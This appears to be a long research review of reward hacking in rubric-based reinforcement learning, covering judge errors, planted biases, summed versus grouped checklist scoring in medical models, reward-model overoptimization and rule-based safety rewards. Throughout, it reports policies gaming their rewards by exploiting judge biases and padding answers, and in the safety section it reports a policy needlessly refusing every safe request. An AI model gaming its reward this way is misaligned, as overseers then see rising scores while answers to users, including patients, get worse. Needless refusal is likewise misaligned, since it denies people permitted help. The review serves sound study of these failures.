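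The researchers also found a way to tell, without a panel, when to stop training. They put the checklist into the policy's instructions, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without the checklist. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. When the original medical model could read the checklists, the panel gave it 0.75, about twice the best score it reached through training with the weak judge. The model could already meet most of the criteria, so it mainly lacked knowledge of what was in the hidden checklists.

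### How judges make mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. The examples here apply them to the bicarbonate question:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The answer shows the calculation but not the lower dose |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer gives a lower dose but never explains why |
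| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | The answer recommends "careful" use of bicarbonate, not 150 mEq |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the same errors rather than new kinds.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, directly tested whether judges check for the required content. In one example, a heart patient asks how often to have check-ups and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires a question about where the patient lives. The policy's response only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it the point.

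GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training, deleting everything that met the criterion and leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82.0% of the points it had given the intact answers, and GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, awarded 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general remarks instead, the judges awarded 93.1% and 95.0% of their original points, respectively. The required content therefore made some difference, but most of the credit didn't depend on it.

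Even leading models make mistakes as judges, though better judges should make fewer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested leading models on checklists for research and programming tasks and found substantial noise in their verdicts. Taking a majority vote of several verdicts helped, but each extra verdict helped less.

### Planting a bias in the judge

A judge's biases do harm when some answers trigger them and others don't. A judge that was equally generous to every answer would do little harm, because training only compares answers with one another. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about measurement in *Rubric Dropout*: a fixed bias can't produce a gap between two judges that grows during training.

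These are hard to study in an ordinary judge, which may have many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses this reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. The researchers recorded the bonus separately from the rest of the reward, so they could see when the policy began to get the bonus in ways that lowered the rest.

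They trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, with four planted biases on each of two tasks. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Health advice | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Health advice | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
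| A set format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health advice | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Within each task, the policy exploited a feature sooner when its odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that happen to contain it. This explanation is plausible, but each task has only three cases.

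In the other two runs, the policy never exploited the bias, probably because its answers contained the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

How hard a feature was to produce mattered here too. After exploitation began, most of the features spread quickly, but the set format spread slowly. When simply asked to use each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time with the format and at least 95% of the time with each of the others. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast the format spread.

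Exploiting the bonus also made the answers worse. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for certain words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. These biases were much simpler than those of a real judge, and the bonus was large, so the experiment is better evidence of how exploitation develops than of how much damage to expect in practice.

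### When the checklist leaves things out

Even a perfect judge would reward only what is on the checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one they had trained on medical questions under the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when grading with the checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when comparing the answers without them.

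They also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The checklists help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of writing. Less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted material, including 3.6% for factual correctness. During training, the share of criteria the policy met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for including things and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for avoiding them. One of the easiest ways to earn points is to tell the reader to see a doctor, and credit for such safety warnings rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

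Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Those that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false was no higher. The extra errors seem to come from the policy making more claims, rather than from each claim being less reliable.

The comparison without checklists probably favoured the original model, however, because the instructions told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to rank a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. No doctors compared the answers. Even so, all three judges rated the trained model lower on every quality except completeness and, in some cases, safety, so the instructions are unlikely to explain the whole result.

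A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Across all the runs, training lowered the overall rating in medicine by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science the losses were 1.65 and 0.31. The remaining loss may come from criteria missing from the checklists, from adding up the points, which lets easy items make up for hard ones, or from both. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test these explanations by changing the checklists.

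HealthBench scores had shown the weak judge's mistakes, but they did not show this problem. On HealthBench questions, the checklist score of the model trained with the strong judge rose by about half during training, while its overall rating without the checklist fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench also scores answers with checklists, so it is a held-out test of the judge's accuracy but a poor test of whether checklists reward the right things.

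### Why optimization harms what the score omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show mathematically why leaving something out of a score can be dangerous. They make these assumptions:

- A person values several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources.
- The score counts only some of the attributes, and rises with each one it counts.
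- The optimizer keeps going until the score is as high as it can get.

If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the score counts. This would raise the score, so the score could not already have been at its maximum.

In their example, a website recommends content to its users. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they only count the first two in the score. Users' limited attention means that the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the site starts with 2 for each counted attribute and 6 for each omitted one:

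| Stage | Each counted attribute | Each omitted attribute | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| No spare attention left | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best balance | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Further optimization | 6.8 | 2.0 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises at every stage. The true value, the sum of all four attributes, rises at first but ends below where it started. Someone who checked the site early would have concluded that the score was working well.

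The loss in this example is limited because no attribute can go below zero. The paper's main theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. If changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, optimizing an incomplete score can eventually make the person worse off by any amount. This condition typically holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less, or requires giving up more, than the last.

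The result does not apply if the optimizer cannot change the omitted attributes, or if the designers can keep changing the score as the world changes. Stopping early also helps, as the middle of the table shows, but the designers need a way to know when to stop.

A language model's answers only partly fit these assumptions. Conciseness, which competes directly with completeness, fell the most in the medical experiment. Accuracy competes less directly, because a model could in principle learn to give more complete answers without making more mistakes. Training also stopped after a few hundred steps and included a small penalty for moving away from the original model, so the omitted qualities could not fall all the way to their minimum.

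*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) offers a model that seems closer to this case. It adapts 1991 work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which employees neglect tasks that are hard to measure. An AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among different qualities, and the score only partly determines how. Omitted qualities then get less effort than they should, though not necessarily none. A quality that the score weights too lightly can also get too little effort, which may have happened to factual correctness, with its 3.6% of the weight.

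### Writing better checklists

Some of the gaps arise because language models write most of the checklists. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked judges to pick the better answer in each of 1,147 difficult pairs. Judges were right 27 percentage points more often when people wrote the checklists than when models did. The models were good at listing explicit requirements but often missed implied ones. For example, someone who wants to explain blockchain to their grandparents needs an answer without jargon, even if they don't ask for one.

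Having people write the checklists may not be enough, though. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on doctors' checklists scored 34.8% on HealthBench, compared with 35.9% for policies trained on checklists written by a model that had a good answer to consult.

Adding pitfalls to the model-written checklists didn't change the score either, which was 37.2% with and without them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to write because the writer has to anticipate the policy's most common or serious mistakes. HealthBench may also have been the wrong test for pitfalls, since by Mahmoud and colleagues' count about three-quarters of its scoring weight goes to what an answer contains.

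## Clinical advice models: what happens when checklist points are summed

Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether missing criteria or summed points had made their medical model's answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of summing by keeping the checklists' wording and changing only the method of combining points. Summing caused a good part of the decline in quality, but not all of it.

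### Higher coverage, worse answers

Liu and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions that each had a checklist of about 30 criteria. In each of 300 training steps, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 questions, or about 154,000 answers in total. Another language model, Doubao-mini, judged each answer against the criteria, and the reward was the share of available points the answer earned. Liu and colleagues trained each model three times, and the figures below are averages across those runs.

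They then measured two things on HealthBench. *Coverage* is an answer's score on the detailed checklist for its question, which is the same kind of score as the training reward and the one researchers usually publish. *Appropriateness* is the answer's score on separate criteria that practising doctors wrote and that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether the answer makes the right decision for this person, for example by saying clearly that they need emergency care. A third model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both.

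| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 characters |
| After training on summed points | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 characters |

In the larger model, too, coverage rose (from 31.4 to 36.4) while appropriateness fell (from 62.5 to 29.5). Someone who tracked only coverage would have concluded that training was working.

One user in the test wrote only "My baby has a fever." Two of the doctors' criteria apply to this message. The first is that the answer should recommend care with enough urgency and not bury the advice in text. The second is that it should ask for the missing facts that decide whether this is an emergency, such as the baby's age, or explain what to do in each likely case. The trained 4B model wrote 10,890 characters and met neither criterion. In its answer to another question, it advised calling 911 only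 after 2,165 characters.

Two judge models that were given no checklist also chose the untrained 4B model more often. It won 66% of the comparisons with a clear winner when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, and 94% when GPT-5.6-luna was.

### Why the policy collects easy points

One of the training checklists is for a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. It has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. An answer gets 8 points for stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has just said. It gets 10 for listing the warning signs that call for urgent care, and 7 for mentioning whiplash or muscle strain.

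When points are summed, a policy that becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet a criterion gains, on average, a tenth of that criterion's share of the total weight, however hard the criterion is to meet. Judging correctly how urgent a case is takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while reminding someone to drink water takes almost none and may earn as many points. The policy therefore does best by collecting the easy points first. A Medicare insurer has a similar incentive, because it is paid for each added diagnosis whether or not the patient needs treatment.

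This argument about incentives doesn't prove that a model will learn to collect the easy points in training, but it implies a prediction that researchers can check without training a model.

### Testing the reward before training

Liu and colleagues took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, edited them in several ways, and recorded how each edit changed the summed reward:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (out of 100) |
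|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | +1.1 |
| Name a specific relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Add correct, relevant material that no criterion requires | +22.7 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Paraphrasing an answer changes the reward by about one point even though the meaning stays the same, so changes of that size are probably noise. Deleting the most important advice therefore does not detectably lower the reward. Adding extra material raises the reward most, presumably because the judge counts it towards criteria for similar items. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops the most important advice and names one extra item gains about 6 points.

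This test measures how much each change to an input would raise the score, whereas the Kenyan experiment measured how hard each input was to change. The test takes far fewer resources than a training run. However, Liu and colleagues chose edits that mirror what trained policies do, and someone who had never seen such a policy might not know which edits to test.

*RubricRobustness* describes a tool that damages answers an automatic grader has already scored. The study's two graders, one medical and one general, reliably detected reversed statements but often failed to lower the score for irrelevant padding. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote answers to exploit model-written checklists on questions that the evidence could not settle. In 8% to 26% of cases, a dishonest answer scored at least as well as an honest one.

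### What the controls ruled out

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as before, so length is an obvious possible cause of their low appropriateness scores. Liu and colleagues halved the limit on answer length, which made the answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness hardly changed (27.1, compared with 26.0). Cutting length alone is therefore not enough to fix the problem, although these answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

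The decline also appeared when a different model judged the results. GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven versions of the model in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, and scored the summed version far below the untrained one (14.4 against 33.7). But the size of the effect depended on the judge. When the judge was Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, coverage rose by 17.7 points and appropriateness fell by only 8.2. A developer who used one family of models for both training and testing would therefore have seen a large gain and a modest loss.

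A *KL penalty* lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the original model, which might keep it from going wrong. Mild penalties reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness:

| Strength of KL penalty | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| 0.005 | 28.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 |

The strongest penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but mainly by keeping the policy close to the untrained model. The policy's coverage was less than 2 points above that model's.

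Liu and colleagues also tested whether bad training data could be the cause. They used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate finished answers. The answers were released with the same collection of checklists, and each was the best of six according to its checklist. The resulting model reached 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and its coverage was about as high as that of any version they trained by reinforcement learning. So the checklists were useful for picking the best of six answers, and did harm only when a policy could search for high scores over thousands of attempts. The comparison is imperfect because the imitated answers may have been better than anything the small model could write. Supervised training also lowered the 8B version's score on a test of graduate-level science by 12 points, whereas reinforcement learning on summed points raised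 it by about 7.

Finally, Liu and colleagues tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no points for formatting or duplicates, and deducted points for needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) treats weighting and aggregation as separate choices, since any set of weights can be used with any way of combining scores. Tripling the points for a hard criterion increases the reward for meeting it, but the model can still collect the easy points.

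### Credit only for complete groups

Liu and colleagues' repair uses *protocol-level rubrics*. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of handling a case. It also gives each group a *failure clause*, a sentence naming faults that cancel the group's points whatever else the answer contains. For the car accident, the groups look like this:

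| Group | Points | The group fails if the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | Presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Gives only harmless explanations |
| Tests to expect | 36 | Doesn't mention scans of both painful areas |
| Clear communication | 20 | Uses jargon without explaining it |

Let q be 1 if an answer complies with a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. (For a behaviour that the answer should avoid, q is 1 if the answer avoids it.) The score for group k is the product of the q values in that group:

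sₖ = q₁ × q₂ × …

A single 0 makes the whole product 0. The reward is then

R = (W₁s₁ + W₂s₂ + … + W_K s_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

where Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k. In practice the judge reads a description of the whole group, including the failure clause, and gives one verdict.

To see how this changes the incentive, take a group of three equally weighted criteria that the policy meets with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Suppose that these probabilities are independent and that this is the only group. This table shows the expected reward, and how fast it rises as the policy gets better at one criterion:

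| | Summed | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = 0.67 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Rate for an easy criterion | 1/3 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Rate for the hard criterion | 1/3 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

The policy gains equally from improving any of the three criteria under a sum, but grouping makes improving the hard criterion worth 4.5 times as much as improving either of the others, because those are usually met already. Raising the hard criterion from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.081 to the grouped reward and 0.033 to the sum.

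Grouping can also give every answer to a question the same reward, which leaves training with no signal from that question. An answer completes this group only 16% of the time, so there is about a 24% chance that all eight answers to a question fail. If the policy met the hard criterion only 2% of the time, this would happen with 88% of questions. When Liu and colleagues put each checklist into a single group, about two-thirds of their sets of eight answers received identical rewards, and coverage was lower than with several groups.

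### How well the repair worked

All of these versions of the 4B model trained on the same medical questions:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups, with the original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the original criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The rewritten groups did slightly better. The model trained on the rewritten groups answered the user's message about the baby's fever in 5,277 characters and met both of the doctors' criteria.

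All-or-nothing credit doesn't seem essential, and Liu and colleagues accept this. A version that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, and a judge that read the original checklist and gave a single score from 1 to 10 did about as well as grouped scoring. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from a separate project on a medical model with 31 billion parameters, supports using one overall score. After 200 training steps, a version trained with summed points scored higher on a difficult part of HealthBench than one trained with an overall score (56.2 against 50.5), but its answers were about twice as long. After an adjustment for length, the summed version scored only 3.8, against 31.9. The adjustment penalises long answers, so the lower score isn't independent evidence that the advice was worse. The developers suggest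 that an overall score stops rising once another detail no longer changes the judge's opinion, whereas a sum always rewards the next detail.

Some evidence also counts against strict grouping. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, mapped which criteria depend on others. For example, an answer shouldn't get credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. When they withheld all credit from a criterion whose precondition failed, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 on a set of HealthBench questions, slightly below the 56.7 it got with a plain sum. Reducing the credit instead of removing it raised the score to 62.9. They suggest that strict rules remove deserved credit because one wrong verdict from the judge can cancel several right ones. Liu and colleagues' judge reads each group as a whole, which may explain why strict grouping worked better for them.

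### Still below the untrained model

The repaired 4B model scores 36.8 for appropriateness, well below the 54.1 it started with. One reason is that the reward still sums points across groups. An answer about the car accident that fails to recognise an emergency can earn the other 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. Extra material can still help complete another group, and the repaired model's answers averaged 9,800 characters. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which an answer that fails any essential criterion gets no reward.

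The test before training had suggested that the repair would be incomplete. Under the new reward, recommending a needless medical test lowered the score by 5.8 points, but deleting the most important advice still lowered it by only 2.2.

It's less clear that the repaired model is worse overall. The untrained model gives cautious answers that leave out much of what is on the checklists. When judges compared the two models' answers without a checklist, the untrained model won 33% of the clear decisions with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 80% with GPT-5.6-luna.

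No doctors rated these models' answers. On a separate set of answers that doctors had labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with the doctors was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.65 that doctors reached with one another. It did worse on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

Summing also did less harm outside medicine. Liu and colleagues trained separate models for four subjects and judged their answers on general criteria, such as whether they dealt with the main request first:

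| Subject | Change in appropriateness after training on summed points |
|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 |
| Science | −11.2 |
| General dialogue | −7.1 |
| Writing | +16.0 |

The decline may have been largest in medicine because its checklists award so many points for naming a relevant item. Science checklists often require a derivation, so just naming a term did not raise the reward, although adding correct material still raised it by 10.8 points. It is uncertain whether science declined at all, because in comparisons without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always chose the trained science model, while GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained one.

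Nobody has explained the improvement in writing. Adding material raised the writing reward by 18.9 points, almost as much as in medicine, so the test before training would have given a false warning. People also sometimes want breadth. On questions that ask for a survey of research, the model trained on groups scored slightly below the one trained on sums because it left out minor topics.

### Missing criteria or summed points?

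Mahmoud and colleagues blame the checklists, which mostly rewarded answers for including certain content and rarely penalised mistakes, while Liu and colleagues point to the adding up of points. Both teams took their medical checklists from the RubricHub collection, so different checklists are unlikely to explain the disagreement.

Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence is only correlational, and they trained each version only once. Liu and colleagues changed how the points were combined but kept the wording the same, so their result is much stronger evidence about the cause.

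However, another of their experiments supports Mahmoud and colleagues. They added one criterion to every checklist, asking the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person. This is how appropriateness changed:

| Reward | Original checklist | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of points | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 43.1 |
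| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the missing criterion to the sum improved results by 8.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.9 points from grouping the original criteria. Doing both worked better than doing either alone, so each change seems to fix something the other doesn't. The new criterion measures nearly the same thing as the doctors' criteria, so this is an easy test for it, and Liu and colleagues leave it out of their method for that reason. But adding it didn't reduce coverage, and the gain shows that a sum can do considerably better with a more complete checklist.

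Failure clauses also partly serve to add missing criteria, because they name faults the original checklist may not mention. Removing most of them lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5.

Lv and colleagues also found that the wording of criteria and the way their scores are combined both matter. Writing each criterion's preconditions into its text, while still summing the points, raised the average score on three benchmarks from 66.5 to 70.2. Keeping the original text but reducing a criterion's credit when its preconditions were unmet raised it to 73.3. They note that no method of combining scores can make up for a criterion missing from the checklist. But their benchmarks also score answers with checklists, so they may not detect the kind of harm that Liu and colleagues measured.

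Even with the added criterion, the best version scores 10 points below the untrained model. A weak training judge may account for some of the remaining gap. Liu and colleagues used Doubao-mini as the judge in all of their reinforcement learning and changed the judge only when testing finished models. For the model trained on summed points, the related judge Doubao-lite accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on 44% to 46% of the doctors' criteria, compared with 27.5% for the untrained model. This resembles the exploitation that Mahmoud and colleagues found with a weak judge, but Liu and colleagues did not train with a stronger one.

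## Fixed rules, checklists and learned reward models compared

Training on checklists can make a medical model's answers longer and, by some measures, worse. The usual alternative is a large reward model trained on human preferences, but nobody can check such a model by reading it. Some tasks also allow a fixed rule that a computer applies, such as comparing a final answer with the correct one. Researchers have studied all three, but very few experiments compare them directly.

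### Learned reward models under pressure

The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Human judgements were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these choices to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

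They applied pressure through reinforcement learning and through *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy generates n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. This selection doesn't change the policy itself.

To measure the pressure, they used the *KL divergence*, which captures how far the final mix of answers has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R, counted from its starting level, follows these curves:

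- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

For each method, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization pulls it down. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well for n up to 60,000.

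Larger reward models had a lower β. The highest gold score that best-of-n can reach is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles it. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted reward models of every size, so a larger reward model postponed the decline without speeding up the early gains. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

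One riddle from the experiment asks what is full of holes but still holds water. These are some of the answers that a reward model with 12 million parameters picked:

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

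The small model picked the right answer from ten candidates but no longer picked it when there were more. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so it too is only a proxy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves don't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want.

They attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, since normally distributed errors alone would only have slowed the rise.

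Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on people's choices. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

Gao and colleagues did not test a short list of rules, so their results don't show that simple rewards fail sooner. A neural network with 3 million parameters is less capable than one with 3 billion, but it is no easier to read, and its features are still learned rather than chosen by people.

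### Newer reward models still have weak spots

Learned reward models improve slowly with more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score reached with each reward model. This score grew roughly in line with √(log M). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), squaring the number of comparisons would raise it by 41%. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but M and √M fitted far worse.

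Aouad and colleagues' theory also implies that a developer with little data should stop optimizing early, because the useful amount of optimization, measured by KL divergence, grows only with log M. They tested best-of-n and a way of reweighting existing answers, but did not train any policies.

Current reward models also have specific weaknesses that an average can hide. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested eight open models on pairs of answers, each consisting of a good answer and one with a planted flaw. For most of the pairs, two lawyers wrote or revised questions and good answers on law and compliance. A language model then rewrote each good answer to add one flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping the length and structure. The test covered 13 kinds of flaw. The table shows how often each reward model scored the good answer higher, where guessing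 would give 50%:

| Reward model | Parameters | Average | Worst kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 68% | 34% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 70% | 46% |
| GRM | 3 billion | 74% | 21% |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama) | 3 billion | 83% | 66% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71% | 43% |
| FsfairX | 8 billion | 72% | 40% |
| Skywork (Llama) | 8 billion | 84% | 61% |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 80% | 61% |

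The largest model came third, behind one with 3 billion parameters. Size seems to help within a family, since the larger InternLM2 model beat the smaller one by ten points. This fits Gao and colleagues' result, because their reward models shared a design and training data. Across families, differences in training evidently matter more than size.

The test used fixed pairs of answers and trained no policy against the eight models. GRM preferred answers without caveats 79% of the time, which looks easy to exploit, but the test doesn't show how quickly a policy would learn to do so.

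Developers can partly repair a learned reward model without retraining it. The model computes its score as w·h, where h is a long list of numbers describing the answer and w is a list of weights. *HARVE* takes the cases where the model preferred the flawed answer, finds the average direction in which h moves from the good answer to the flawed one, and removes that direction from w. This raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by about 21 percentage points and had little effect on other flaws. But developers need examples of a flaw before they can remove it. With a checklist, they may be able to spot a problem before they have examples, such as the low weight on factual correctness in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical checklists.

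### OpenAI's safety rules

A safety policy is easier to write down than most things people want from a chatbot. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, turned one into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward is then

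total reward = learned reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is one of these probabilities, or the probability that the answer belongs to a broader class such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content". There are 18 to 23 of these inputs, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse firmly or decline with sympathy. The learned reward covers general helpfulness.

OpenAI's researchers fitted the weights so that better answers outscored worse ones by a set margin. The fitting took a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 questions per type of response were enough. The researchers hand-labelled only 518 answers to tune the instructions for the model that judges the statements.

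They compared three policies. The first used a reward model trained only on helpfulness. For the second, annotators also ranked answers to requests involving safety, and the reward model learned from these rankings. The third used the first reward model plus the rules. Members of the research team then rated the answers without knowing which policy wrote them:

| Reward | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
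|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety rankings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best balance between avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding needless refusals, but the human rankings produced the safest model. On a public set of unsafe requests, 99.8% of that model's answers were free of unsafe content, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with the rules. A developer who cared much more about unsafe answers than about needless refusals might prefer the reward learned from human rankings.

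The first policy trained on human rankings had done much worse, refusing every safe request in the test, which gave it a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues traced this to the training data, where only a third of the examples with safe requests included a refusal ranked as bad. As a result, the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety rankings made up 1% of the reward model's data, and nobody noticed the fault until training was over. Mu and colleagues fixed it by adding refusals as bad examples. Under the rules, a needless refusal loses points directly.

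The rules still depended on an accurate judge. The largest judge correctly assessed about 94% of the statements on the hand-labelled answers, and the smallest about 44%. Policies trained with weaker judges refused more safe requests.

The weights mattered less than one might expect, as Dawes found with exam grades. When the researchers replaced the fitted weights with evenly spaced ones, from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content, the policy usually refused more safe requests but was sometimes safer. When they multiplied these weights by ten, the policy was about as safe as the one trained on human rankings and refused far fewer safe requests.

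This is good evidence that a short set of rules can do a well-defined job better than a learned reward, but weaker evidence about gaming. The experiment compares policies near the end of training, so it doesn't show which reward would have failed first under more optimization pressure. It also used the rules alongside a learned reward. When the researchers removed the learned reward for safety-related requests in one variant, needless refusals rose slightly.

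### DeepSeek's answer checks

Rewards for mathematics can be even simpler. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero using two equally weighted checks. The first was whether the final answer was correct, which a program can decide by comparing it with the known answer or, for code, by running it on test cases. The second was whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers.

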